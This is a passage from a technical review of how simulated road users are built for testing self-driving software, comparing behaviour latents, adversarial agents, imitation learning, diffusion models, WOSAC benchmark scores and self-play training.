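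Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, use four numbers per road user, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. They score each recorded path on the four scales, with penalties for such things as passing close to another car. They subtract the score that is typical of the scene, so that a driver on an empty road does not count as careful merely because nobody was near. Then they standardise the result, so that 1 means one standard deviation above average. The latent is

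$$\lambda = \tilde G + \eta,$$

where $\tilde G$ holds the four standardised scores and $\eta$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A network learns to generate the recorded path from the scene and the latent. In a simulation, the user can set any of the four numbers and leave the rest open.

Control somewhat reduces realism. The model scored 0.7145 on the 2025 edition of WOSAC, against 0.7855 for the best entry in Lu and colleagues' comparison, and that figure depended on selecting from 128 generated candidates. The speed and acceleration controls had strong effects, but the safety control was weaker because the recordings contain few close calls for the network to learn from. Turning up the control for staying on the road did not make cars leave the road less often.

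A control can also appear to work when it does not. The speed scale penalises fast driving, and when the researchers turned it up in an early version, 76% of the cars stalled. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed at the normal setting and 89% at five times that setting, where the number of extra stalled cars more than doubled. More broadly, Rahmani and colleagues note that the harder a user pushes a style, the further the model moves from its training data.

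Because the latents come from real drivers, a simulator can draw them in realistic proportions, which is not possible with Gigaflow's weights. But each latent summarises only a few seconds of driving, so it may reflect either a lasting style or a temporary circumstance, such as running late.

### Rewarding policies for being different

Before either of these methods, Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2020), in *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded policies for differing from each other without specifying how they should differ. They noted that random policies are diverse but follow paths that make no sense. Tuning a reward by hand tends to produce small variations on one good driver.

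They trained several policies side by side, each with the reward

$$r = r^{\text{env}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\!\left[d_{KL}(\pi,\pi')\right].$$

Here $r^{\text{env}}$ rewards ordinary driving, $d_{KL}$ measures how differently two policies would act in the same situation, the average is over the other policies in training, and $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps the bonus small. They saved copies of the policies throughout training and discarded any that failed more than 10% of the test scenes. They picked one of the rest at random, then repeatedly added the policy that differed most from those already chosen.

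The test was a right turn across oncoming traffic on a simulated road that followed Japanese rules, with cars limited to about 7 km/h. Out of 14,400 saved policies, 50 competent ones chosen at random drove paths that were 1.48 m apart on average. Careful selection alone raised this to 2.90 m, and adding the bonus raised it to 3.18 m, so most of the gain came from choosing well among policies that ordinary training had already produced. The bonus also cut the number of competent policies from 3,926 to 1,236.

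In a further test, the oncoming cars could react, and the ten selected policies handled the turn in recognisably different ways. Six gave way, each at a different place and in a different manner. Two swung wide to the left to let the other car past, and two did not yield. Shiroshita and colleagues did not compare these policies with human drivers, so it is unclear whether two in ten is a realistic share of drivers who do not yield.

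### Adversarial road users

An *adversarial* road user is designed to cause trouble for the ego vehicle. In the simplest version, a developer trains it by reinforcement learning on the negative of the ego vehicle's reward. This quickly exposes weaknesses that might take years to appear in ordinary traffic.

Simulated road users made to attack the ego vehicle may move unnaturally because, as *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out, real road users do not try to cause collisions. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker that rushes into the opposite lane and hits the ego vehicle. If both cars are doing 45 km/h and the attacker swerves from 20 m away, they collide in under a second, even if the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 8 m/s².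 Such a crash does not test the software, because no driver could have avoided it. The problem is worse in dense traffic with several attackers, which also stop trying to reach their own destinations, so the traffic as a whole becomes unrealistic.

To restrain the attackers, some developers also reward them for keeping to their lane and reaching their goals. *SaFeR* (2026) starts from a learned traffic model, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, and lets the attacker choose only among the probable ones. The paths stay smooth and look human, but a series of individually plausible moves can still be very unlikely as a whole. If each move towards the ego vehicle has a probability of 0.2, given the moves before it, eight in a row have a probability of about 1 in 390,000.

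Zhang, Xue and colleagues use a less direct attack. Their simulated drivers each have a *social value orientation*, a number for how they weigh their own benefit against others', and they choose their moves partly based on what they know of each other's orientations. The adversary can influence the cars only by giving drivers false information about these orientations, for example that a selfish driver is considerate. Each driver then acts sensibly on a mistaken belief, which is much closer to how real accidents happen than deliberate ramming is. But the attack requires drivers to exchange such information, which human drivers do only through signals and movement.

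### Keeping rare events rare

Different driving styles and different outcomes are part of realism, since a model that matches human driving has to reproduce both in the right proportions. For rare situations, though, realism and diversity conflict. Suppose one driver in 1,000 enters the junction well after the light has turned red. A perfectly realistic simulator shows this on average once in 1,000 lights, and a tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A simulator that shows it at every tenth light is more useful for testing how the software copes, but it no longer matches real traffic, and software trained in it might learn to creep through green lights.

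The same conflict appears wherever people generate data on rare events. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of methods for doing this, reports that models that stay close to the historical record may overfit its few extremes, while models built for diversity may generate physically impossible cases. In driving, most recorded traffic is also uneventful, so the 1-in-1,000 driver may not appear in the recordings at all. A developer then has to invent both that driver's behaviour and how often it occurs.

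The right mix of typical and rare behavior depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how often the software will crash, a tester needs rare events to occur at their true rate, or needs to know how much the simulator exaggerates that rate and correct for it. To find out whether the software can handle a late red-light runner, it makes sense to simulate hundreds of them, as long as a competent driver could have avoided the crash. To compare two versions of the software in rain, the other traffic should be typical, so that rain is the only unusual condition.

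Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that different tests need different simulated road users. Those for ordinary traffic should copy typical behaviour, and those for stress tests should reliably start realistic near-collisions. Either kind can fail by producing the wrong number of crashes. They point out that cars controlled by the top two entries in the 2024 edition of WOSAC collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%. These rates are too high for ordinary traffic, and because the events are unintended, engineers have to separate real failures of the driving software from errors in the simulation.

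Some evidence supports mixing recorded traffic with artificially generated hard scenes when training a behaviour model, as opposed to testing driving software. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) trained simulated drivers on both, which worked better than the alternatives in most comparisons. No human had driven the hard scenes, so the researchers could count only collisions and road departures there. The simulated drivers learned to get through rare situations more safely, but this may not be how people get through them.

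## Learning road users from recorded driving

The highest-scoring behaviour models on WOSAC, including SMART and CAT-K, learned from recordings of human traffic. The usual training set is Waymo's, which Ahmadi and colleagues report as 486,995 scenes of 9.1 seconds each, or about 51 days of traffic. The models differ in how they represent movement and in how much they train in simulated traffic.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

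*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats each pair of a recorded situation $o$ and human action $a$ as a separate example. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i),$$

the total log-probability it gives to the human actions. In every example, a human driver's earlier actions led to the situation.

In closed loop, each situation the policy faces depends on its own earlier actions, so a small bias can grow. If a simulated car travels at 15 m/s and its heading drifts by a quarter of a degree per second, it is 3 cm off course after one second, half a metre after four, and 2.1 m after eight, which puts it well over the lane line. People rarely drive there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next errors may be larger.

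In the worst case, a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step until its first mistake, and then makes one at every later step. The probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon t$, so the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$. If a mistake did not affect later steps, the expected number would be $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the 80 steps of a WOSAC simulation, the worst-case bound is 3.2 mistakes, compared with 0.08 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

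In traffic, the errors also spread from one road user to others. *Hi-FLoop* (Fan and Han, 2026) points out that a wrong position can change who has right of way, and therefore what everyone else should do. If a simulated car reaches a four-way stop half a second late, it may lose its turn to a driver who should have waited.

### Training inside the simulation loop

One remedy is to let the model make its errors during training. TrafficSim (Suo et al., 2021) was an early example for city traffic. Its network samples one set of random numbers for the whole scene and turns it into plans for all the cars at once, so that the plans fit together. The simulator moves the cars half a second along their plans, and the network then plans again from the new positions. Every step is differentiable, so training can trace an error at the sixth second back to the earlier decision that caused it.

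At each simulated step $t$, the training loss is

$$\lambda(t)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-\lambda(t))\,L_{\text{collision}}.$$

The first term penalises distance from the recorded paths, and the second penalises overlapping cars. The weight $\lambda(t)$ shrinks during the run because the simulated scene drifts away from the recorded one, making the recorded path a worse guide. The recordings covered eight seconds and the runs lasted twelve, so only the collision term applied in the last four seconds.

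Suo and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Training method | Cars in a collision within 12 seconds | Traffic rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, plans of half a second | 5.92% | 10.19% |
| Cloning, plans of five seconds | 2.32% | 3.43% |
| In the loop, plans of half a second | 1.28% | 3.30% |
| In the loop, plans of five seconds | 0.60% | 3.02% |
| The same, with the collision penalty | 0.50% | 2.77% |

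Closed-loop training cut TrafficSim's collisions by more than three-quarters when plans were short. Longer plans also reduced collisions, even without closed-loop training, while the explicit collision penalty added little. Later models have replaced TrafficSim but still have to solve the same problem.

### Motion as a vocabulary

SMART's design comes from language models, which predict the next word of a text from a fixed vocabulary. SMART's vocabulary consists of short movements, called *motion tokens*, and the model predicts which one each road user will make next.

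Wang, Xiang and their co-authors follow SMART's and CAT-K's method for building a vocabulary of movement tokens. A clustering algorithm picks 2,048 typical half-second movements from the recordings, such as going straight on at 8 m/s or braking in a gentle left-hand bend. The software replaces each half-second of recorded driving with the nearest token. It converts the map similarly, into 1,024 kinds of five-metre line segment. The network takes the map and the road users' past movements as input and gives a probability to every movement token. Training raises the probability of the token that the human's movement matched.

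The model represents an eight-second future as 16 tokens per road user, one for each half-second of movement. At each step, it samples a token for every road user, moves them all, and takes the new scene as input for the next step. At a yellow light, it can assign half the probability to tokens that brake and half to tokens that keep going, so it does not have to average the two into a car that runs the red light. Researchers can also use such a model as a reference for road users that learn by self-play, because it assigns a probability to any movement.

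Random draws sometimes produce unlikely tokens, which can be serious mistakes. A scene with 30 road users has 480 draws, so if one draw in 1,000 is such a mistake, the scene has a 38% chance of at least one. Developers therefore draw only from the $K$ most likely tokens, which is called top-$K$ sampling. With CAT-K, Wang and colleagues found collisions in 13.9% of scenes when $K$ was 16, 15.7% when it was 32 and 19.4% when it was 64. A smaller $K$ means fewer crashes but also fewer of the unusual movements that people make.

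Ahmadi and colleagues note that tokens that each cover half a second may also make road users slower to react in fast-changing traffic. Road users who draw their tokens separately can also choose incompatible moves, for example when two merging drivers each assume that the other will yield. Fan and Han address this by generating eight possible futures for the whole scene and keeping every road user in the same one for the entire run.

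*Apollo World*, a large simulator from November 2026, still uses next-token road users, with a fallback module that takes over when one gives an invalid response.

### CAT-K: practising close to the recording

SMART learns by behaviour cloning, so it suffers from compounding error. CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K", is a way of fine-tuning it in closed loop. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) and Fan and Han both describe the method:

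1. The model starts from a recorded scene and lists its $K$ most likely tokens for each road user.
2. Instead of drawing one at random, the software picks the token that takes the road user closest to where the human went.
3. The simulator moves everyone, and the next step starts from the positions they reached.
4. At each step, training raises the probability of the token that best leads back towards the recording.

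If a simulated car is 20 cm left of the recorded one, the model now learns to steer slightly right, a correction that cloning alone would never teach it. The car never strays far, so the recorded path remains a sensible target.

CAT-K improved SMART slightly in Wang and colleagues' tests, reducing its collision rate from 5.5% to 4.7% and raising its WOSAC score from 0.7630 to 0.7647. In the same tests, CAT-K's cars behaved abnormally more often as a simulation went on, so errors still accumulate. Longer training didn't help in Ahmadi and colleagues' tests, where the score peaked within the first pass over the data and was slightly lower after five.

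*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) argues that relying on the recording limits what the model can explore. If the recorded driver stopped at the yellow light, step 2 will choose braking whenever it is among the likely tokens, so the model gets no practice at what follows when that car drives on.

### Removing noise from a whole scene

Diffusion models, which also generate images, produce the movements of all road users together. During training, the software takes the recorded accelerations and turning rates of everyone in the scene, $\tau_0$, and mixes them with random noise $\epsilon$:

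$$\tau_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ rises, so $\tau_k$ ranges from an almost clean recording to almost pure noise. A network learns to recover the clean movements from the noisy ones, given the map and the recent past. The software simulates a future by starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly to remove a little noise each time, so different starting noise gives a different future.

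Each pass covers the whole scene, so a later pass can correct conflicts left by an earlier one, for example by holding back one of two cars heading for the same gap. Researchers can also steer the process by nudging every pass slightly towards a goal, such as a near-collision with the ego vehicle. This is harder to do with next-token models.

Diffusion models long scored below token models. Lu and colleagues list the diffusion model VBD at 0.7200 on the 2025 edition of WOSAC, well below the token models.

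Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, closed this gap by adding a second source of data. Most recordings for training road users reduce a street to boxes and lines. A driver who slows down because a wall hides a side street looks, in such data, like a driver who slows down for nothing. The lidar on the recording vehicle did register the wall, and lidar scans need no human labelling. AutoWorld works in three stages:

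1. A *world model*, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, learns to forecast which small blocks of space will be occupied over the next few seconds. Most blocks never change, so training gives extra weight to those that do.
2. A diffusion model generates everyone's movements for eight seconds, using the forecast as an additional input. The simulator carries out the first second and then plans again.
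3. A sampling method pushes the simulated runs of a scene apart from each other, while favouring runs without collisions or road departures.

The lidar helped most where the recording vehicle's view was blocked. In the most obstructed nuPlan scenes, a diffusion model that used only boxes and lines had a collision rate of 58%. Adding lidar data directly to its input reduced the rate to 43%, and AutoWorld's rate was 15%. When a separate planner drove the ego vehicle, AutoWorld's cars collided with it at a rate of 10% if the planner was rule-based and 13% if it was learned, compared with 35% and 38% for Nexus, another diffusion model.

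### The realism score as a reward

*RLFTSim* uses reinforcement learning on a trained SMART model to raise its WOSAC score directly. This is difficult because WOSAC gives one score to a whole set of 32 runs, which provides little information about which runs were good. Scoring each run alone would give a very noisy signal, since one run provides too little data for a good histogram.

Ahmadi and colleagues instead measure how much each run contributes to its group. If $S_{-i}$ is the score of the group without run $i$, and $N$ is the number of runs, the reward for run $i$ is

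$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{-j} \;-\; S_{-i}.$$

Suppose a group has four runs, the number used in training, and leaving out each in turn gives scores of 0.76, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.80. Each run's reward is the average of these scores, 0.78, minus the score without that run, so the rewards are +0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. The group scores lowest without the first run, so training makes the tokens in that run more likely. Under simplifying assumptions, the variance of this reward falls with the square of the number of runs, whereas the variance of the single-run reward hardly falls. A further penalty keeps the model close to the original SMART.

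This reward also favours a mix of outcomes that matches the recordings. If three runs stop at the yellow light and one drives on, and the recorded driver drove on, the run that drove on earns the most. In other recordings the driver stops, and the reward favours stopping.

### Scores in 2026

The table gives WOSAC scores for the 2025 edition.

| Model | Main method | Score in Ahmadi and colleagues' table | Score in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' table |
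|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Next-token cloning | 0.7824 | 0.7814 |
| CAT-K | SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.7856 | 0.7846 |
| TrajTok | Next-token cloning | 0.7861 | 0.7852 |
| RLFTSim | SMART with the score as reward | 0.7867 | 0.7857 |
| SMART-R1 | SMART with closed-loop and reinforcement fine-tuning | – | 0.7858 |
| DecompGAIL | Reward from a discriminator | – | 0.7864 |
| AutoWorld | Diffusion with a lidar world model | – | 0.7865 |

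The two tables differ by about 0.001 for every model they share, and only in the map part of the score. This is probably because Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model full marks for the new red-light feature, which had not been measured for older entries. The same assumption affects weaker models more, raising VBD's score from 0.7200 to 0.7375. RLFTSim's score of 0.7867 against AutoWorld's 0.7865 therefore does not show that RLFTSim is ahead.

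The scores do not show that AutoWorld is better than DecompGAIL. They differ by 0.0001, which is less than the standard error of roughly 0.0003 for a score on about 44,000 validation scenes. All seven models lie within about 0.005 of each other. On a sample of validation scenes, the recorded drivers scored 0.8293 and SMART scored 0.7769. RLFTSim closed about 9% of that gap.

Part of a score can depend on how the 32 runs are chosen. On a set of highly interactive scenes, AutoWorld's score fell from 0.7746 to 0.7597 without the method that makes the runs differ from one another, and to 0.7472 without the world model. The first drop is about three times the difference between SMART and the leaders.

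### Better scores or better traffic

A model trained on the score used to test it may learn to score well without driving more like people. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy for realism, and suggest that scores may level off near the top partly because the metric is flawed. Their experiments provide a partial test, because they also fine-tuned SMART with other rewards.

| Reward | WOSAC score | Collisions | Road departures | Average distance from recording |
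|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SMART) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 m |
| WOSAC score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 m |
| Penalty for collisions and road departures | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 m |

Rewarding the score reduced collisions by a fifth, about as much as penalising collisions directly did. This improvement would be visible to anyone watching the traffic, but it is not fully independent evidence because collisions are part of the score. Distance from the recording, which is not part of the score, barely changed. Road departures fell less than under the direct penalty, perhaps because so many recorded paths appear to leave the road that the score does little to discourage departures.

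Wang and colleagues improved some aspects of simulated traffic, but its WOSAC score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7189. Their system, CRAFT, simulated 15,000 scenes 32 times each with CAT-K and used rules to label abnormal behaviour, such as collisions, driving the wrong way and stopping for no reason. A second network learned from these labels to rate possible next moves, and CRAFT made the higher-rated ones more likely. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, and the overall distributions of speed and turning came closer to the recorded ones.

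Wang and colleagues argue that WOSAC rewards similarity to recordings that lack some context. In one example, a recorded car slows down, probably for something the sensors did not capture, and then vanishes from the data. CAT-K's car slows and stops in the middle of an empty road and scores 0.6120, while CRAFT's car drives on and scores 0.5103.

The paper's own results suggest another reason for CRAFT's lower score. With CAT-K, the average run was 3.88 m from the recording and the best of the 32 was 1.99 m away. With CRAFT, these distances were 3.55 m and 3.34 m. CRAFT's runs were nearly alike, so they lost much of the variety in how people drive. A measure of realism should penalise that, so the lower score was partly deserved.

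The objection is stronger for reactivity. *RLFTSim*'s reward comes from simulations in which one model drives every car, so the model never trains with an ego vehicle that drives differently. Zhang and colleagues did not include RLFTSim in ReactSim-Bench, where CAT-K, though more realistic than SMART, reacted no better.

### What recordings cannot supply

Recordings contain few dangerous moments. Suo and colleagues gave this as a reason for their collision penalty, because a model that only imitates safe driving has no way to learn how bad a crash is. Including more ordinary traffic in the training set adds few dangerous moments.

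Cyclists are also much rarer than cars in most recorded city traffic. Ahmadi and colleagues show a scene in which SMART's cyclist rides off the road, although the real cyclist stayed on it. Fine-tuning corrected this. One scene cannot show how common such errors are, and an average over road users that are mostly cars would hide them.

Traffic light data have gaps because a recording vehicle can see the lights that face it but often not those facing the cross street, so cars there appear to stop and start for no reason. Wang and colleagues found at least one vehicle that ran a red light or stayed put on green in 20.7% of recorded scenes, compared with 38.8% and 36.5% of scenes simulated with SMART and CAT-K. Some of the recorded drivers were surely slow or careless, but wrong or missing signal data would produce the same result. *AXE* (2026) reports that its planner for the ego vehicle can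 also drive through a red light, because its training labels leave out the state of the lights.

Models also learn bad habits when recordings omit the causes of road users' behavior. In the simulations used for CRAFT, the rules marked 13% of CAT-K's half-second steps as abnormal, and more than a quarter of these were unexplained stops. AutoWorld's lidar data can supply some of the missing context, but only for things that the recording vehicle's sensors reached.

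A vocabulary built from recordings has few tokens for rare movements. Wang and colleagues found that on sharp turns, CAT-K's cars sometimes left the road or entered the wrong lane because they chose a poor token. AXE's planner, which picks from 8,192 recorded paths, cannot make a tight U-turn. Checking the choices afterwards, as CRAFT does, doesn't solve this. At one T-junction, the tokens for driving on were not among CAT-K's 32 most likely, so CRAFT had no good move to prefer, and its car, like CAT-K's, slowed down for no reason.

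Finally, no recording shows how people would have responded to a manoeuvre that no driver made. Developers can train a model to make such manoeuvres. Ahmadi and colleagues picked 100 scenes and gave the ego vehicle a goal that the recorded driver did not pursue, such as turning left instead of going straight on. The original SMART passed through the goal in 43% of cases, and the best version fine-tuned to reach goals did so in 75%. The test did not cover how the surrounding drivers responded to the new manoeuvre.

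## Learning road users by self-play

In self-play, the other cars respond to every manoeuvre, including ones never recorded, because each car chooses its own actions and learns from the results. But plain self-play does not use examples of how people drive, so any resemblance to human driving has to come from the reward, the map or something the developers add.

### One network, many drivers

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which all vehicles share one *decentralised* policy. Each car runs the same network on only its own observation and samples its own action from the probabilities the network outputs. At an unprotected left turn, the turning car's observation includes an oncoming car and a goal to the left, while the oncoming car's observation includes a turning car and a goal straight ahead. The two cars therefore behave differently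 despite sharing a network, and neither has access to the other's goal.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator starts hundreds or thousands of scenes at once and gives every car a position and a goal.
2. At each time step every car draws an action. The simulator moves them all and works out a separate reward for each.
3. When the stored experience fills a buffer, the learning algorithm PPO adjusts the network. Actions that turned out better than the network's own estimate become more likely, and PPO limits how far one update can change the policy.
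4. All the cars carry on with the updated network.

Cornelisse and colleagues control up to 64 road users per scene in this way. An 80-step Waymo scene therefore gives up to 5,120 examples to learn from, compared with 80 for a single learner among replayed cars.

Self-play avoids the circularity in the 2020 argument, that good traffic requires good policies and good policies require good traffic. The other cars are copies of the learner, so each update improves them all equally and no one has to build better traffic separately. In Cornelisse and colleagues' simulations, the cars move at random at first and crash often, but a learner can still learn to stay on the road. Once all the copies can do that, cars start to reach junctions and merges together, and giving way begins to matter.

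Self-play, however, only makes a policy better at earning its reward. A policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* points out. Copies of a policy may also pass much closer to each other than people would, because each copy's neighbours react exactly as it would.

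### Gigaflow

Gigaflow ran this loop over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without human data. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, a machine with eight graphics processors could simulate and learn from 42 years of driving per hour. The finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or more than 3 million km according to Sisask and colleagues, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h. If the training traffic was equally slow, the 1.6 billion km amount to roughly 9,000 years of driving, which would take that machine about nine days.

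The 17.5 years come from a test in which the policy drove among its own copies, so the figure measures only how well it drives alongside copies of itself. On the 2023 edition of WOSAC, an outside benchmark, Gigaflow scored 0.619, compared with 0.501 for frozen traffic and 0.645 for the best model trained on recordings. That was a strong result for a policy that had never trained on a human trajectory, although a hand-written controller moved the pedestrians there.

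Gigaflow still relied on human knowledge in its reward. Its developers tuned the reward terms by hand (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* counts nine) and randomised the weights to get varied drivers. According to Wu and colleagues, Gigaflow was also limited by its training maps, which were stretched and skewed versions of a small set of synthetic ones, and by the lack of construction sites, crashed cars and jaywalkers in its scenes.

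### TerraZero

Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition published TerraZero in July 2026. It takes only the maps from recorded driving, and the simulator generates everything else. The version that simulates road users uses about 487,000 maps from Waymo's training set.

The simulator places each road user at random and rejects any position that would cause a collision, break a traffic rule, or leave no sufficiently distant goal within reach. A scene can hold more road users than any recording. To choose a goal, the simulator follows the lanes forward from the starting position and picks a random branch at each fork. It hides the goal from 30% of vehicles, which must then drive sensibly without a destination. Vehicles range in size from compact cars to long buses. By default, each traffic light changes independently of the others, so crossing streams of traffic can both have green, which discourages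 a policy from relying on a green light alone.

Other road users are hand-written. Some are IDM cars with a cautious, normal or assertive driving style, which may change mid-episode. Others follow a planner that simulates a grid of possible paths and picks the best. Pedestrians cross at crosswalks using ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule for crowds, or walk out between junctions. Parked cars, traffic cones and clusters of crashed vehicles block lanes.

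These characters are meant to break the symmetry of self-play. An IDM car does not follow the conventions that copies of a policy develop among themselves, so a copy that relies on such a convention can crash and lose reward. The more of these characters a scene contains, the more a policy benefits from watching what the other car is doing. The remedy is limited because the characters follow formulas, so a policy can learn to handle IDM's behavior without ever encountering human behavior.

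TerraZero also discards much of what it simulates. The network learns little from a car alone on a straight road, so the training program is more likely to pick a stretch of experience the further its outcomes differed from the network's estimates. Simulated driving takes little enough compute that discarding it is acceptable, whereas discarding recorded data this way would be wasteful.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the policies depend on the maps they trained on. Separate policies trained on Waymo's maps, on various sets of nuPlan's cities and on five synthetic towns had average realism scores between 0.720 and 0.731 across the test locations. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Each combination of policy and test location covered only about 100 scenes, so small differences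 mean little. The policy trained on American cities also did not have to discover which side to use in Singapore, because TerraZero's maps include the legal direction of each lane and the reward penalises driving against it.

### Which traffic rules emerge

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu published an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of their city, where they eventually want to run the policy in a real car. Their training scenes put 32 road users in a square 200 m across, with parked cars and scripted pedestrians. The more capable of their two networks has about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of driving, a small fraction of Gigaflow's experience, so some of the network's failures may come from the smaller scale.

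In test scenes built on the Tartu map, the policy followed some rules well. In 127 of 128 scenes where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, the car changed lanes before turning. For left turns, it did so only one to three seconds before the turn, late enough to alarm most drivers.

The copies, however, largely ignored stop lines when settling who should yield. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would have collided if both had held their speed. None of them collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenes, although the side-road car should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one scene. No reward depended on the stop lines, and the copies had evidently found some other way to settle who went first. A person driving the main-road car would expect the other car to wait.

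At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians who stood waiting. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove in front of them in 15%.

The policy also learned to get around a rule that the reward did cover. The training simulator models a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for crossing it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes swung into that lane, passed the end of the line and drove into the junction without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues found this behaviour in 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected in CARLA. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red while a car that has already crossed the line is still entering the junction, and the training simulator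 does not.

The policy got into stand-offs with vehicles it had not trained with. In CARLA, it would pull out to overtake while a car controlled by hand-written rules was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved. These stand-offs, along with the policy's tendency to stop halfway round tight bends, left it blocked in 17% of the test drives. Sisask and colleagues attribute the policy's weaknesses partly to relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate. This fits its training, in which every other moving car was a copy of the policy with its own reward for making progress.

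Sisask and colleagues did get varied drivers from random reward weights, as Gigaflow had. The cars differed in risk-taking, and they kept close to whatever lane position their weights favoured. The exception was cars assigned a position about 0.3 m to the right, probably because the road edge often left them no room.

More training might fix some of these faults, but it is not clear that it would fix the one with stop lines. Sisask and colleagues would like to reward yielding directly but have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data instead.

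### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, had already done this on a small scale, with a method called HR-PPO. First they trained a policy $\tau$ by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of driving, from 200 Waymo scenes. Then they trained a second policy $\pi$ from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the first:

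$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The sum runs over 651 combinations of acceleration and steering. It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The weight $\lambda$ can be small; one of their best results used 0.06.

Each of three policies was tested on 10,000 new scenes, once with copies of it driving every car and once with it driving a single car among replayed ones.

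| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed cars | Goal reached among copies | Goal reached among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from 30 minutes of driving | 14.1% | 14.4% | 49.2% | 44.0% |
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| HR-PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% | 86.7% | 76.3% |

Agents trained by plain self-play crashed three times as often among replayed cars as among copies of themselves. Part of this increase is unavoidable because replayed cars cannot brake, but HR-PPO agents crashed about half as often among the same cars. The cloned policy drove poorly but was still useful for regularizing HR-PPO. Even the recorded actions left the road in more than 12% of cases when the simulator replayed them, compared with 2–4% for HR-PPO agents on the training scenes. The penalty for deviating from the cloned policy made the agents drive more like humans, and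 the reward for reaching the goal removed most of the bad habits.

The 2024 experiments took five days to run 140 million steps. The follow-up, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, ran 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of human driving data raised the WOSAC score from 0.680 to 0.725, but more human data did not raise it further.

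In the follow-up, the distance between simulated and recorded cars under plain self-play was 13.3 m along the road and 2.4 m across it. The simulated cars mostly took the same route as people but drove much too fast, because later rewards count for less and arriving early therefore earns more. They finished in 38 steps on average, against 64 for the anchored policy. The anchor reduced the error to 5.6 m along the road and 1.3 m across it.

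*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger anchor, a CAT-K model trained on Waymo's recordings. The self-play cars choose from the same 200 motion tokens as the CAT-K model, so the training program can compare the two sets of probabilities directly for every car at every step. The CAT-K model receives the whole scene as input, while each car receives only its own surroundings. The comparison therefore gives each car better-informed feedback on every move. It also shows which car made an unusual move, which a crash penalty does not always make clear.

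SPACeR uses the reference model in two ways. One is a reward, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$, which increases with the probability the reference model assigns to the chosen action. The other is a penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is like HR-PPO's but with the policies in the opposite order. Without the penalty, this reward did not help, because it encourages every car to pick the single most likely action. The WOSAC score was 0.69, against 0.70 for the task reward alone. The penalty raised the score to 0.73 and allowed Chang and colleagues to drop the reward for reaching a goal.

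The order of the policies in the penalty matters for diversity. Suppose the reference drives on half the time at a yellow light and stops half the time, and the policy stops 99% of the time. HR-PPO's version of the penalty would be 1.61 and SPACeR's 0.64. HR-PPO's version is large when the policy almost never does something people often do, while SPACeR's is large when the policy often does something people almost never do. This may help explain why simulated runs of the same scene in *SHRED* were 4.19 m apart on average with HR-PPO and 1.41 m apart with SPACeR, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

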